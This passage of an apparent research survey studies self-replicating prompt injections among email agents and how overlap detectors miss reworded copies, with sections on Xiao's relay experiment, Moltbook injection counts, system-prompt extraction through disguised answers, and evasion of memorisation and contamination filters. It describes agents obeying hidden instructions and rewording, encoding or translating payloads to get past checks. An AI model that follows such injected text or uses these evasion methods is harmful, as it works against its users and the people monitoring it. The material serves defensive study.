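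In a later experiment, several models shared a small pool of prompts, and at each step a randomly chosen model rewrote one of them. When Qwen and TinyDolphin shared a pool, their texts settled about two characters apart, because one model added a space at the start and the other added a line break at the end. Those texts would fail a test for identical strings but match on any measure of shared words. With all three models and prompts in several languages, the pool soon became entirely English because TinyDolphin always answered in English. A payload that relied on translation to vary its text could lose that variety in the same way if one model in the group always replied in a single language.

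None of this text is a payload, and it calls for no action beyond another polite reply. The surviving text also sometimes differed from the starting text. One pool began with passages from the Declaration of Human Rights and ended, after more than 900 messages, in a discussion of faulty web-page code. The study used only three models, all tiny by current standards, so the apparent link between size and rewording could come from other differences between them. Still, it gives two reasons for caution about overlap checks. Agents can repeat each other closely when nobody is attacking them, which would cause false alarms, and a model may reword a text without being told to.

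### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Much of the public evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that launched in January 2026. For *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) collected 19,802 posts from the site over three days and counted 506, about 2.6%, that hid prompt injections aimed at agents.

Those are attempts, and the count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. One account wrote 60 of the posts, and 59 of them were duplicates, which is ordinary spam. The example that Riegler and Gautam print contains a request to upvote the post and follow an account, but not to repeat the text, so it isn't a self-replicating prompt. People may also be behind much of this activity. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler describes humans manipulating the bots as well as bots manipulating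 each other.

Other counts differ widely. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* found injections in 10.07% of 137,014 items. It gives a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample, but its count of 4,209 injections in 47,735 items works out at 8.8%, so the higher rate must be based on a different total. A single agent produced 27% of the injections in the earlier sample and 3.1% in the larger one. *No Agent's Land* classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, which is a much broader category. There is no single injection rate for the site, and none of these figures is an infection rate.

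Agents on Moltbook act on what they read. The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents* reports that researchers planted links in posts and drew visits from more than 1,000 agent connections within a week. The links led to a harmless page that recorded the visit. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes attacks on the site that appear to target other agents. But an observer who joined the site for Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* saw no sign that anyone was compromising bots in bulk.

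Self-replication has appeared in more controlled settings. Måløy's Word worm was a researcher's demonstration. The cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 came from simulations in which agents copied the prompts into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

None of these reports documents a prompt that changed its wording as it spread in the wild. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the usual search methods are better at finding text that stays the same. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a later study of Moltbook, used pattern matching to flag specific attacks. Riegler and Gautam recommended that the site filter for known patterns and flag accounts that post identical content more than three times. A prompt that changed its wording each time it spread could evade all of these checks.

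## What do overlap checks miss once the wording changes?

The Virtual Donkey's published tests used only payloads that included a request to be copied, so they can't show what happens when an agent passes on an instruction in its own words. Xiao tried to measure this with DonkeyRail. For each email an agent wrote, the experiment recorded whether later agents carried out the hidden instruction after reading the email, and whether DonkeyRail raised an alarm. The experiment did not use DonkeyRail's score to decide which emails counted as working copies.

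### A task with a new answer each time

The experiment used a line of three email agents. Each agent received a message with a ticket number and a request to confirm a meeting. Its context also held ten older emails, nine of which were filler about stationery stocks and meetings. The tenth contained an injected instruction, which the user had not requested, to add seven to the ticket number, write the result on a separate line, and include the whole procedure in the reply for the next agent.

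Each agent's reply then replaced the tenth email in the next agent's context. Xiao never put the original text back in, so the later agents had only what the agent before them had written.

The sum is harmless, and it shows whether an agent followed the instruction or just copied text. In one chain, the second agent received ticket 812170 and answered 812177, and the third received 812207 and answered 812214. Both answers are the ticket number plus 7. An agent that repeated the number in the email it had read would have got it wrong. Results didn't count if they appeared inside quoted lines, code blocks or the marked section that held the procedure.

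Let *A*ₕ be 1 if agent *h* gives the correct new result and 0 otherwise. The first agent's output *o*₁ is then a functional copy if

$$F(o_1) = \mathbf{1}[A_2 = 1 \text{ and } A_3 = 1]$$

This is a simplified version of the functional test *F*ₙ with *n* = 2. It gives a yes or no from a single run instead of a probability, and it doesn't check whether the third agent passes the instruction on. It also ignores whether the first agent did the sum, because an agent can forward an instruction without obeying it.

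Xiao introduced the procedure with 12 framings and prepared six variants of each: the unchanged text, a paraphrase, a change of format, a reordering of clauses, an indirect quotation, and a version in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. Each of the 72 resulting texts went through a full chain with two models, gpt-6-luna (Luna) and gpt-6.1-sol (Sol). Luna ran with reasoning off and Sol with a low reasoning setting, so differences between them may come from the settings as much as from the models.

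Each model also wrote 192 legitimate test replies for measuring false alarms, with 48 for each of four tasks: writing an ordinary acknowledgement, quoting an old email word for word, paraphrasing one, and reusing one as a template. None of the old emails contained the injected procedure.

### Eight of nineteen working copies got through

With Luna, 19 of the 72 first replies were functional copies. At the default threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail flagged 11 of the 19, a recall of 58%. The sample is small, and Xiao's 95% interval runs from 35% to 77%, but even 77% is well below the 100% recall in the original evaluation.

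With Sol, none of the first replies was functional, and no agent did the sum in any of the 216 outputs. This suggests that Sol resists this particular instruction, but these outputs can't be used to measure DonkeyRail's recall because they contained nothing for the check to catch.

One of the missed chains contained tickets 812170 and 812207. Its first reply scored at most 0.214 on METEOR and 0.013 on the classifier. Sol's first replies in an earlier run of the experiment averaged between 0.19 and 0.22 on METEOR, and none of them carried a working instruction. This working copy therefore had no more word overlap than emails about meetings have anyway.

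DonkeyRail compared each reply with the variant Luna had read, so the misses must come largely from changes Luna made while writing its reply. The instruction was to carry over the entire procedure, but Luna reworded it. Zhang and colleagues saw similar drift in their worm when agents regenerated its text.

### Which variants worked

Xiao breaks down the earlier run by variant. That run used the same 72 texts with different ticket numbers. Luna produced 13 functional copies, and DonkeyRail caught seven of them. Each row below covers 12 first replies per model, and the METEOR averages include replies that didn't work.

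| Variant | Functional copies (Luna) | Average METEOR (Luna) | Average METEOR (Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 of 12 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase | 6 of 12 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Change of format | 4 of 12 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Reordered clauses | 0 of 12 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Indirect quotation | 1 of 12 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Encoding | 2 of 12 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The first row is surprising because the original wording never worked in this run, but half of its paraphrases did. A tester who tried only the original would have concluded that Luna was immune.

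The experiment doesn't show why the paraphrases did better. The unchanged procedure opens with an invitation to role-play, a common feature of jailbreaks, and training may have made Luna less likely to comply with it. Luna also wrote the paraphrases, and may follow text in its own style more readily.

The counts are also noisy because each text had only one chain per run. Seven of the 72 texts produced functional copies in both runs, six only in the earlier run, 12 only in the main run, and 47 in neither. If every text had been equally likely to work, only three or four would be expected to succeed in both runs (13 × 19 / 72 ≈ 3.4). Some texts therefore seem better than others, but the result for any one text depended a good deal on luck.

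Overlap poorly predicted which variants worked. Replies to the reordered texts had a higher average METEOR score than replies to the encoded texts (0.32 versus 0.24), but they included no functional copies, while the replies to the encoded texts included two. In one encoded chain, all three agents did the sum correctly, but the classifier scored the first reply at only 0.007.

A separate set of probes shows the same problem without a language model. Xiao altered a short procedure in various ways, then used a program to decode each result and check whether the required steps were still there. The table gives two of these probes and the score DonkeyRail's published weights would produce for each.

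| Altered text | Steps intact? | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 encoding | Yes, after decoding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| One required step removed | No | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |

DonkeyRail would pass the version that still contains every step and flag the broken one. But the probe assumes that the reader decodes the text, and real agents often fail to decode it or don't act on it. Only two of the 12 encoded texts led to functional copies in the earlier run.

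### False alarms on copying that the user asked for

In the main run, DonkeyRail flagged 70 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies (36%) and 98 of Sol's (51%). Almost all of these false alarms were on two of the four tasks.

| Task | Luna: completed | Luna: flagged | Sol: completed | Sol: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 48 of 48 | 0 | 48 of 48 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 44 of 48 | 2 | 47 of 48 | 2 |
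| Quotation | 22 of 48 | 37 | 47 of 48 | 48 |
| Template reuse | 8 of 48 | 31 | 46 of 48 | 48 |

For Luna, DonkeyRail was more likely to flag a harmless email that the user had asked the assistant to copy than an email carrying a working payload. It flagged 68 of the 96 quotation and template replies (71%), compared with 58% of functional copies of the injected instruction.

Luna's total is lower than Sol's partly because Luna did the work less well. By Xiao's strict check, which requires the full source text, Luna completed 30 of the 96 quotation and template tasks, while Sol completed 93. DonkeyRail flagged all of these completed replies, so an assistant that copies more reliably will set off more false alarms. If an office blocked flagged drafts instead of showing a warning, completed tasks across all four types would fall from 122 to 90 for Luna and from 188 to 93 for Sol.

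The check cannot distinguish requested copying from injected copying because it receives only the old emails and the draft, not the user's request. An assistant that quotes a notice at its user's request can produce the same three overlap values as one that quotes it because it is following a hidden instruction.

How much this matters depends on how often people ask for copies. Half of the legitimate tasks in the main run called for heavy copying, probably far more than in most offices, so 36% and 51% should not be read as forecasts. But even a small share of requested copies can cause trouble. If one draft in 20 is a requested copy, and DonkeyRail flags all of these and nothing else, the false-positive rate is 5%, more than three times the 1.5% in the original evaluation.

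The split was even clearer in the earlier run, where, for both models, DonkeyRail flagged all 64 quotations, all 64 reused templates and none of the 64 acknowledgements.

A filter meant to exclude quoted material made the overlap check worse on the earlier run. Xiao removed quoted lines, code blocks and the marked section for the procedure before scoring. The number of functional copies caught fell from seven to zero, and all 128 false alarms remained. Luna had evidently put much of the copied procedure inside the marked section, while the legitimate quotations were mostly ordinary text in the reply.

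A rule that looked for an unquoted result line did much better, flagging 10 of the 13 functional copies and no legitimate replies. But the rule works only if the defender already knows what the payload makes agents write, and Xiao chose it after seeing the data.

### Raising the threshold

Operators who get too many false alarms can make a detector less sensitive. To test this, Xiao collected another 192 legitimate replies from each model and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score among them. At most three of those replies (less than 2%) could then raise an alarm, and none did.

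On the test replies, the stricter threshold caught only one of Luna's 19 functional copies. It still raised 15 false alarms on Luna's legitimate replies (8%) and 69 on Sol's (36%).

Recall drops because requested copies score so high. A faithful quotation scores close to 1, so the threshold has to be even closer to 1 to avoid flagging it. In the earlier run, the calibrated threshold of about 0.99998 produced no false alarms on the test replies, but it also caught no functional copies.

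The remaining false alarms in the main run have a different cause. Unlike the earlier run, the main run tested request templates that weren't in the calibration set. It also used new formats for the old emails, and some of the resulting replies scored higher than anything in the calibration set. Since both changed, the experiment can't show which one mattered. Either way, an office that tunes the threshold on its current mail could get false alarms again when somebody introduces a new form.

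### An error in the published rates

While rebuilding the classifier, Xiao found a mistake in the public code that came with the Morris II work. The mistake affects the rates the code reports at the 0.5 threshold for all 21 versions of the detector, which pair each of three classifier types with each of the seven possible combinations of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR.

The code reads these rates from a ROC curve, which is a list of thresholds with the recall and false-positive rate at each one. If 0.5 isn't on the list, the code draws a straight line between the entries on either side and reads off a value. This can give the wrong rate, because the true rate changes only when the threshold passes a reply's score. The code should instead count the replies that score at or above the threshold.

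The error is largest for a decision stump, a classifier that applies a single test, such as whether BLEU is above some cut-off. A stump can give only two scores, and with groups this well separated, one is close to 1 and the other close to 0. With the threshold at the high score, the false-positive rate is about 0.015. With the threshold at the low score, it is 1 because every reply passes. A threshold of 0.5 is roughly halfway between the two scores, so the straight line gives a false-positive rate of about 0.5.

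The code therefore reports a false-positive rate of 0.500 for the BLEU stump, but a direct count gives 0.015 (23 of 1,500 harmless replies). The stump catches 1,491 of the 1,495 replies labelled as worms. The Virtual Donkey's headline rate is also 0.015, but only by coincidence, as it comes from a different classifier at a different threshold. Cohen and colleagues report false-positive rates between 0.499 and 0.504 for all seven stumps in their paper, which looks like the same mistake.

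The difference is small for logistic regression with all three measures, the version Xiao used in the relay experiment. The code reports 0.0216, and the direct count gives 29 of 1,500, or 0.0193. Counting directly changes at least one of the two rates in all 21 versions, and the false-positive rate in 19 of them.

In both examples, the mistake made the detector look worse than it was. It doesn't affect the AUC, which is still 0.998 for the three-measure version. The labels used to compute that AUC are a more serious reason to doubt it.

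### Labels based on a fixed phrase

Xiao checked how closely the recorded labels match the presence of the role-play phrase that the public code looks for. All 4,981 replies labelled as worms in the training data contain the phrase, as do all 1,286 in the phishing file, 1,408 in the supermarket file and 1,434 in the Clinton file. No reply labelled harmless does. But in the file with new jailbreak texts, only 86 of the 1,579 replies labelled as worms contain the phrase, so those labels must come from some other rule.

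The label and the classifier's score agree almost perfectly because they measure much the same thing. The score measures copying, and a reply that contains a distinctive phrase from the payload has almost certainly copied part of it.

Such labels could be wrong for some replies in the phishing file. Of the file's 1,500 replies, 214 are labelled harmless. The harmless Enron replies are in a separate file, so these 214 were probably written with the hostile email in the context. Some of them may have passed on the instruction in other words, but nobody tested this by giving them to another agent.

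In Xiao's relay, none of Luna's 144 first replies across the two runs contains the role-play phrase, so the old rule would have labelled all 32 functional copies as harmless. When Xiao compared the scores of those 32 copies with those of Luna's 384 legitimate test replies, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The AUC of 0.53 combines 0.64 in the main run and 0.41 in the earlier one. Much of the gap comes from the different shares of requested copies among the legitimate replies. If functional copies always scored above ordinary replies and below requested copies, the AUC would equal the share of legitimate replies that aren't requested copies, which is one half in the main run and one third in the earlier one. The actual figures are a little higher but follow the same pattern. In an office where people rarely ask for quotations or templates, the AUC would probably be well above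 0.53.

Among first replies to the injected texts, functional copies of the instructions also tended to have higher overlap scores than replies that didn't work, with an AUC of 0.72 in the main run and 0.79 in the earlier one. DonkeyRail has some ability to detect a payload that Luna has partly reworded, but it loses most of that ability when it also has to distinguish the payload from legitimate copying.

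Xiao points out that the drop from 0.998 to 0.53 can't all be attributed to the labels, because the two figures also come from different emails, models and tasks. A fair comparison would need one set of replies with both kinds of label. Neither study has one, because the old replies have no record of what later agents did and the new replies never contain the phrase. Xiao does prove that, in principle, a perfect AUC against one label guarantees nothing about the AUC against another.

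### One mechanism and no adaptive attacker

This is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. Xiao's supplement includes the code, the requests and the responses, so others can check the counts.

The experiment is also narrow. All 72 texts contain the same arithmetic procedure, and Luna wrote most of the variants, so the 12 framings are closer to versions of one attack than to 12 separate attacks. Xiao put every payload straight into the next agent's context, whereas the assistant in a real email system would first have to retrieve it, and retrieval was the bottleneck for Morris II. The 26% of first replies that were functional therefore doesn't measure how often the attack would infect a real assistant.

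The models had no rule against adding extra lines, and the sum was harmless. They might refuse more often if the instruction asked for something damaging. More refusals would change how many payloads spread, but would probably matter less for DonkeyRail, which scores the wording of the payloads that still get through.

A defender might also retrain the classifier on mail that includes requested quotations. Its weights came from the original training data, and the Clinton test suggested that they don't suit every mailbox. Retraining could balance the three measures better, but it couldn't separate a requested copy from an injected one when both have the same overlap values.

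The test's most important limit is that it didn't include an adaptive attack, which probably makes DonkeyRail look better than it would against a determined attacker. Xiao fixed all the variants in advance and didn't select any by score, so the eight misses happened without anyone trying to evade the check. An attacker who could see the scores might cause more misses, though no experiment shows how many more.

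Nobody seems to have published a test of any replication check against an adaptive attack. Cohen and colleagues left it out of their preprint, and the abstract of their peer-reviewed version mentions a review of guardrails and their trade-offs but no adaptive attack. Zha and Wang tuned payloads to survive summarising and paraphrasing, but had no detector to evade. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* still repeats the original figures, noting that they apply to the reported test distribution.

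The closest test of attacks adapted to a defence looks at a different defence. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that can poison themselves after reading a planted text, and tries to prevent this by adding a security warning to the agent's prompt. The original text succeeded 41.8% of the time without the warning and 0.7% with it. Three versions rewritten to get around the warning succeeded at most 1.3% of the time. It remains open whether the warning would work against an attacker who extracts its exact wording and optimises a text against it.

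The rewritten texts in *EVOMAL* were also weaker when there was no warning, succeeding between 28.8% and 34.6% of the time, so evasion made the attack somewhat less effective in that setting. A defender using an overlap check can't count on the same drop, because in Xiao's earlier run the paraphrases worked better than the text they replaced.

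## How did other overlap checks fare against rewriting?

Attackers have been rewriting code and text to get past matching programs since at least 1990. The cases below cover computer viruses, network worms and three language model filters from 2022 and 2023. None involves a self-replicating prompt, so the figures are not estimates for an email assistant. The cases do show which kinds of rewriting defeat a match, and when a defender can find something the attacker can't rewrite.

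### Viruses that change with each copy

Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, byte sequences that occur in a known virus and in no ordinary program. Once someone had analysed a sample, a simple search could find every identical copy. Computer scientists have proved that no program can recognise every possible virus, but a scanner can still be useful if it catches the ones in circulation.

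In 1990, Mark Washburn wrote 1260, the first known polymorphic virus. He started from the published code of an older virus, Vienna, and added a cipher. Each copy of 1260 consisted of encrypted code and a short routine to decrypt it. The routine varied from copy to copy, because a fixed one would have made a good signature for detecting the virus.

A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, so an antivirus scanner can run the suspicious program in an isolated environment, wait for the decrypted code to appear, and search it for a signature. This works as long as the decrypted code is the same in every copy.

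Metamorphic viruses remove that weakness by rewriting the code itself. Simile, a Windows virus from March 2002, rebuilt its own program before infecting new files. Such viruses often translate their code into an intermediate form, edit it and translate it back. They might swap instructions for equivalent ones, such as calculating 6 − 2 instead of 3 + 1, reorder instructions that don't depend on each other, or insert instructions that do nothing. The rewriting engine also rewrites itself, so no part has to stay the same. In the terms used here for prompts, each new virus is a functional copy that may share almost no text with its parent. The engine is large, though, and made up about 90% of Simile's code.

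### What a worm cannot rewrite

Newsome, Karp and Song (2005), in *Polygraph*, argued that worms give defenders more to detect than viruses do. A user or another program starts a virus, so its author can rewrite all of it. A worm has to break into a server through a particular flaw, so part of what it sends has to fit that flaw.

Some bytes in a worm's message can take any value, and a polymorphic engine can re-encrypt the worm's code each time. The remaining bytes are invariant, meaning the attack fails if they change. Newsome and colleagues looked at more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all required some invariant bytes. One reason is that a message must follow the server's protocol closely enough to reach the faulty part of the program. Another is that the attack typically overwrites an address in memory to make the server jump to the attacker's code, and only a few addresses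 work.

These fixed pieces are short, and many of them also occur in ordinary traffic. Polygraph, the system the paper introduced, therefore combined the strings that recurred in a pool of suspicious messages into one signature. To make the test hard, the researchers filled all the changeable bytes with random values, as an ideal polymorphic engine would. The table gives the results for a worm that exploited the Apache web server, with false alarms measured on a ten-day record of 125,301 web requests. All four signatures caught every worm sample.

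| Signature | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Longest string that all samples share | 92.5% |
| Best single string | 0.008% |
| All shared strings, in any order | 0.0024% |
| All shared strings, in a fixed order | 0.0008% |

The last figure amounts to one false alarm in the whole record. Polygraph needed only three samples of the worm to reach that result. With two, its signature included strings that the samples shared by chance, and it missed every new variant.

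The paper also explains why the strings should be unbroken. A signature of four letters that must appear in order, with anything in between, will match a random 1,000-byte message 54.8% of the time, whereas a signature of three consecutive letters will match only about 0.006% of the time. (The paper prints 0.0000595%, apparently a probability with a percent sign added by mistake.) ROUGE-L also ignores gaps, which may help explain why it gave so many more false alarms than METEOR when Cohen and colleagues tested each measure alone.

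### Worms with almost nothing fixed

Attackers can mislead the program that learns the signature. In one trick that Newsome and colleagues described themselves, a worm carries fixed but unnecessary strings until they end up in the signature, then drops them so that the signature stops matching. The same three researchers examined such attacks more fully a year later in *Paragraph*.

An attacker can also choose a flaw that puts few constraints on the worm's code. In *Catch Me, If You Can*, Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna (2007) wrote a worm in PHP, a scripting language for websites. It exploited an application that ran code submitted by visitors, so it didn't need to overwrite a memory address. A script can also do the same job in many different forms. Their rewriting engine took only 408 lines of code.

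Polygraph and a newer system, Hamsa, were tested on 15,049 variants of the worm. The conditions favoured the defence because the suspicious pool contained only worms. When Polygraph generated one signature for the entire pool, the signature caught every variant but also flagged about half of the ordinary traffic. It effectively blocked every request for the site's index page, including those from ordinary visitors.

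Polygraph could instead group similar samples and write a signature for each group. It then missed 15.9% of the variants when its signatures allowed strings in any order and 18.2% when they required a fixed order. An early version of the paper gave 83% and 92%, but Van Gundy and colleagues found an error in Polygraph's reporting and corrected the figures. In the example they print, Hamsa's signature raised no false alarms but missed 91.8% of the variants, because it consisted mostly of character pairs that had recurred by chance in the encrypted code.

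A worm that tries enough targets can keep spreading even if the detector misses only 16% of its attempts. By the branching arithmetic used earlier for prompts, this worm would keep growing if each infected server tried seven vulnerable ones and every unblocked attempt succeeded, since each server would then infect about 1.1 others on average (7 × 0.159 ≈ 1.1).

In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) proposed a signature that describes the flaw instead of the attack. They built it by analysing the vulnerable program to work out which inputs would trigger the flaw. In principle, the signature matches every attack on the flaw, including metamorphic ones, because it doesn't depend on resemblance to an earlier attack.

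### Blocking verbatim training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can reveal private information or infringe copyright. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offered a setting that blocked suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested how much protection such filters give. GitHub hadn't published its exact method, so they also built a stricter filter, called MemFree.

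MemFree checks each token as the model writes. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and chooses one. If that token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data, MemFree sets its probability to zero and the model picks another. Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that occasionally reports a match that isn't there but never misses a run it has stored. To save space, the filter stores only runs that occur more than once in the training data.

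MemFree blocked those runs as intended, but the output often stayed close to the original. For GPT-Neo models of all sizes, the BLEU score between the filtered output and the true continuation averaged around 0.6. When the filter removed a token, the model often chose a near-equivalent, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or different whitespace. In some cases, changing about one token in ten was enough to get an otherwise faithful copy past the filter.

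No one had told the model to evade MemFree. When MemFree blocks an exact copy, the next most likely text is often a near copy. An overlap check that does more than show a warning could have the same effect. For example, if an email assistant had to redraft each flagged message until it passed, it might turn exact copies of a payload into reworded ones.

Ippolito and colleagues also got past Copilot's filter by changing the style of their requests. When they gave Copilot the start of a famous routine from the computer game *Quake*, it stopped before completing the routine. When they changed the variable names to French, Copilot wrote the rest of the routine with French names, and the filter did not block it.

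A looser definition of copying catches more of these cases. When the authors counted any output with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorised, they found up to twice as many as with exact matching. But they chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples, and warned that a defence based on it could raise many false alarms.

### Blocking leaks of a system prompt

Developers often control a chatbot with a system prompt, hidden instructions that come before the user's message. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how easily users can get a model to reveal it. They also tested a filter that returns an empty answer if the output shares any run of five words or word pieces with the system prompt. Like the Virtual Donkey, this filter compares the output with text in the model's context, but a single short match triggers it.

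The basic attack asks the model to repeat what it has read. Without the filter, the attack recovered 86% of system prompts from GPT-4. With the filter, the success rate was 0% for GPT-4 and two other models.

The researchers then asked models to disguise their answers, by adding symbols between the words or using a simple cipher, and reversed the disguise afterwards. They counted an attempt as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The table shows their results averaged over three collections of prompts.

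| Model | No filter, plain answers | Filter, disguised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 95.2% | 72.3% |

The filter worked well only with the model that was worst at following the request for a disguise. Most of the successful attacks disguised the text by adding symbols, because none of the three models could use the cipher effectively. A defender could strip out symbols before comparing the texts, but would then have to anticipate other disguises, such as translation. A request in Japanese got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions in Japanese, while the same request in English failed, probably because a filter blocked the English text.

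Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito expected filters to become less effective as models improved. That may not be true for prompts that spread, because the next model has to both decode the disguised instruction and follow it. Few of Xiao's encoded texts worked, even with newer models.

### Removing test questions from training data

If a model has seen a test's questions during training, its score will overstate its ability. Developers therefore search training data for text that overlaps with the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when checking GPT-3 and 50 characters when checking GPT-4. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the training data contains the same questions in different words.

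One example comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" A model that has learned the answer to one has learned the answer to both, but the questions share no run of more than two words.

Yang and colleagues tested whether reworded questions keep their effect by training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a reworded copy of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its score on the original test rose from 54.8 to 85.9. Training on reworded questions from GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, raised its score on that set from 28.7 to 95.3. This functional test measures how the reworded text affects the model rather than how similar it looks to the original.

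They then compared different detectors on 200 pairs of MMLU questions, half of them a question with its reworded version and half of them random pairs. The measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pairs that are true cases:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches no true cases scores 0. The ranges below cover algebra, sociology and US history.

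| Detector | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0.816–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, standard model | 0.980–0.995 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.939–1 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| Language model as judge | 1 | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

The overlap check's scores of zero may be a result of how the rewrites were made. In the paper's rewriting procedure, a model writes a new version of each question, a detector checks it, and the model tries again if the detector catches it. The paper suggests word overlap as the detector for this step. If the authors used it for these pairs, they kept only versions that the overlap check missed, so its score had to be zero. That would still be a fair test of the check against an attacker who can query it. But nothing suggests that they tested the embeddings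 or the judge this way, so the table probably overstates how well those two would do against such an attacker.

Word overlap also produced false positives. It matched unrelated algebra questions because they had the same list of true-or-false answers, much as DonkeyRail flagged legitimate emails that reused a template. With embeddings, the right similarity threshold depended on the subject. A threshold of 0.8 might suit algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

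The judge did best overall, but it is also the most expensive option. To limit the cost, Yang and colleagues show it only the training items that embeddings rank as most similar to each test question, so it can't catch a reworded question that ranks too low.

The judge flagged 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, as having reworded versions in CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model. As with MemFree, the rewording was a side effect of having a model write the text, and apparently nobody had meant to hide the problems.

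### What carries over to prompts

A virus or worm has to carry its own rewriting engine. The engine takes up space, and its output may contain traces that a scanner can find. When Newsome and colleagues generated 100 decryption routines with Clet, an engine available at the time, some byte strings appeared in all 100. A prompt can use the model that reads it to do the rewriting. At most, it needs a sentence asking for new wording, and the model can reword that sentence too. In Xiao's experiment, Luna reworded the procedure without an instruction to do so. Upgrading the assistant's model may also give any payload a better rewriting engine.

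Searching for invariant bytes is also less promising for prompts than for worms. A worm has invariant bytes because the server's program responds only to particular inputs. A language model can respond to the same request in many wordings and languages, so nothing in a prompt has to stay constant except any web address or file name that its action depends on. A program that looked for strings shared by several reworded copies would probably have the same trouble as Polygraph had with the PHP worm. It could select phrases that are common in ordinary mail, or accidental matches that the next copy lacks.

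One disadvantage for the attacker is that a model rewords a prompt less dependably than a metamorphic engine rewrites a program. The engine swaps instructions for exact equivalents, so the new program should work as well as the old one. A model's rewording can drift, as it did in the ClawWorm study.

The success rates for the three text filters can't be used as rates per hop either. In the system-prompt tests, the researchers undid the disguise after a single answer. In the MMLU experiment, the model went through the reworded questions 16 times during training. A payload in an email has to work on an agent that reads it once, and that agent's reworded copy then has to work on the next agent.

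The signatures proposed by Brumley and colleagues have no obvious counterpart for prompts. They depend on a specific flaw in a program, which an analyst can describe and a developer can fix. A self-replicating prompt exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, and an email assistant needs some of that tendency to do its job. To recognise a payload in any wording, a defender therefore has to judge what the text means or what it is meant to make the model do.

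## Can measures of meaning catch reworded copies?

A reworded payload may share few words with its source but still mean much the same. A semantic-similarity detector compares texts by meaning, using embeddings like those an email assistant already computes to retrieve old mail. No published study seems to have tested such a detector on prompts that change at each hop. Xiao scored the relayed emails only for shared wording and left other measures to later work. The most closely related evidence comes from attempts to trace paraphrased AI text and to spot injected instructions.

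### How the comparison works

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding. Developers often train it on pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other, so that texts with the same meaning end up with embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. For two embeddings **u** and **v**, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

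The formula multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Whether a score is high depends on the encoder. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023), an encoder called P-SP gave an average score of 0.76 to pairs of paragraphs that different people had translated from the same passage of a novel, and 0.09 to random pairs of paragraphs from the same book.

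A detector could embed a draft, compare it with each email in the model's context, and warn the user if the highest cosine similarity passes a threshold. The Virtual Donkey works the same way but uses a different measure of similarity. This check would take little compute because the assistant has already embedded its stored mail.

### Short payloads in long replies

A single embedding represents the whole reply, so a short payload has little influence on it. P-SP, for example, averages over all the words in a text. Suppose a reply has *n* passages of equal length on unrelated subjects, and one of them restates a payload. If that passage has a cosine similarity of *c* with the payload, the whole reply has a similarity of only *c*/√*n*.

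| Passages in the reply | Score for an exact copy | Score for a typical paraphrase (*c* = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The incoming email may dilute the payload too. If the payload is one of four unrelated passages in that email, every score in the table halves.

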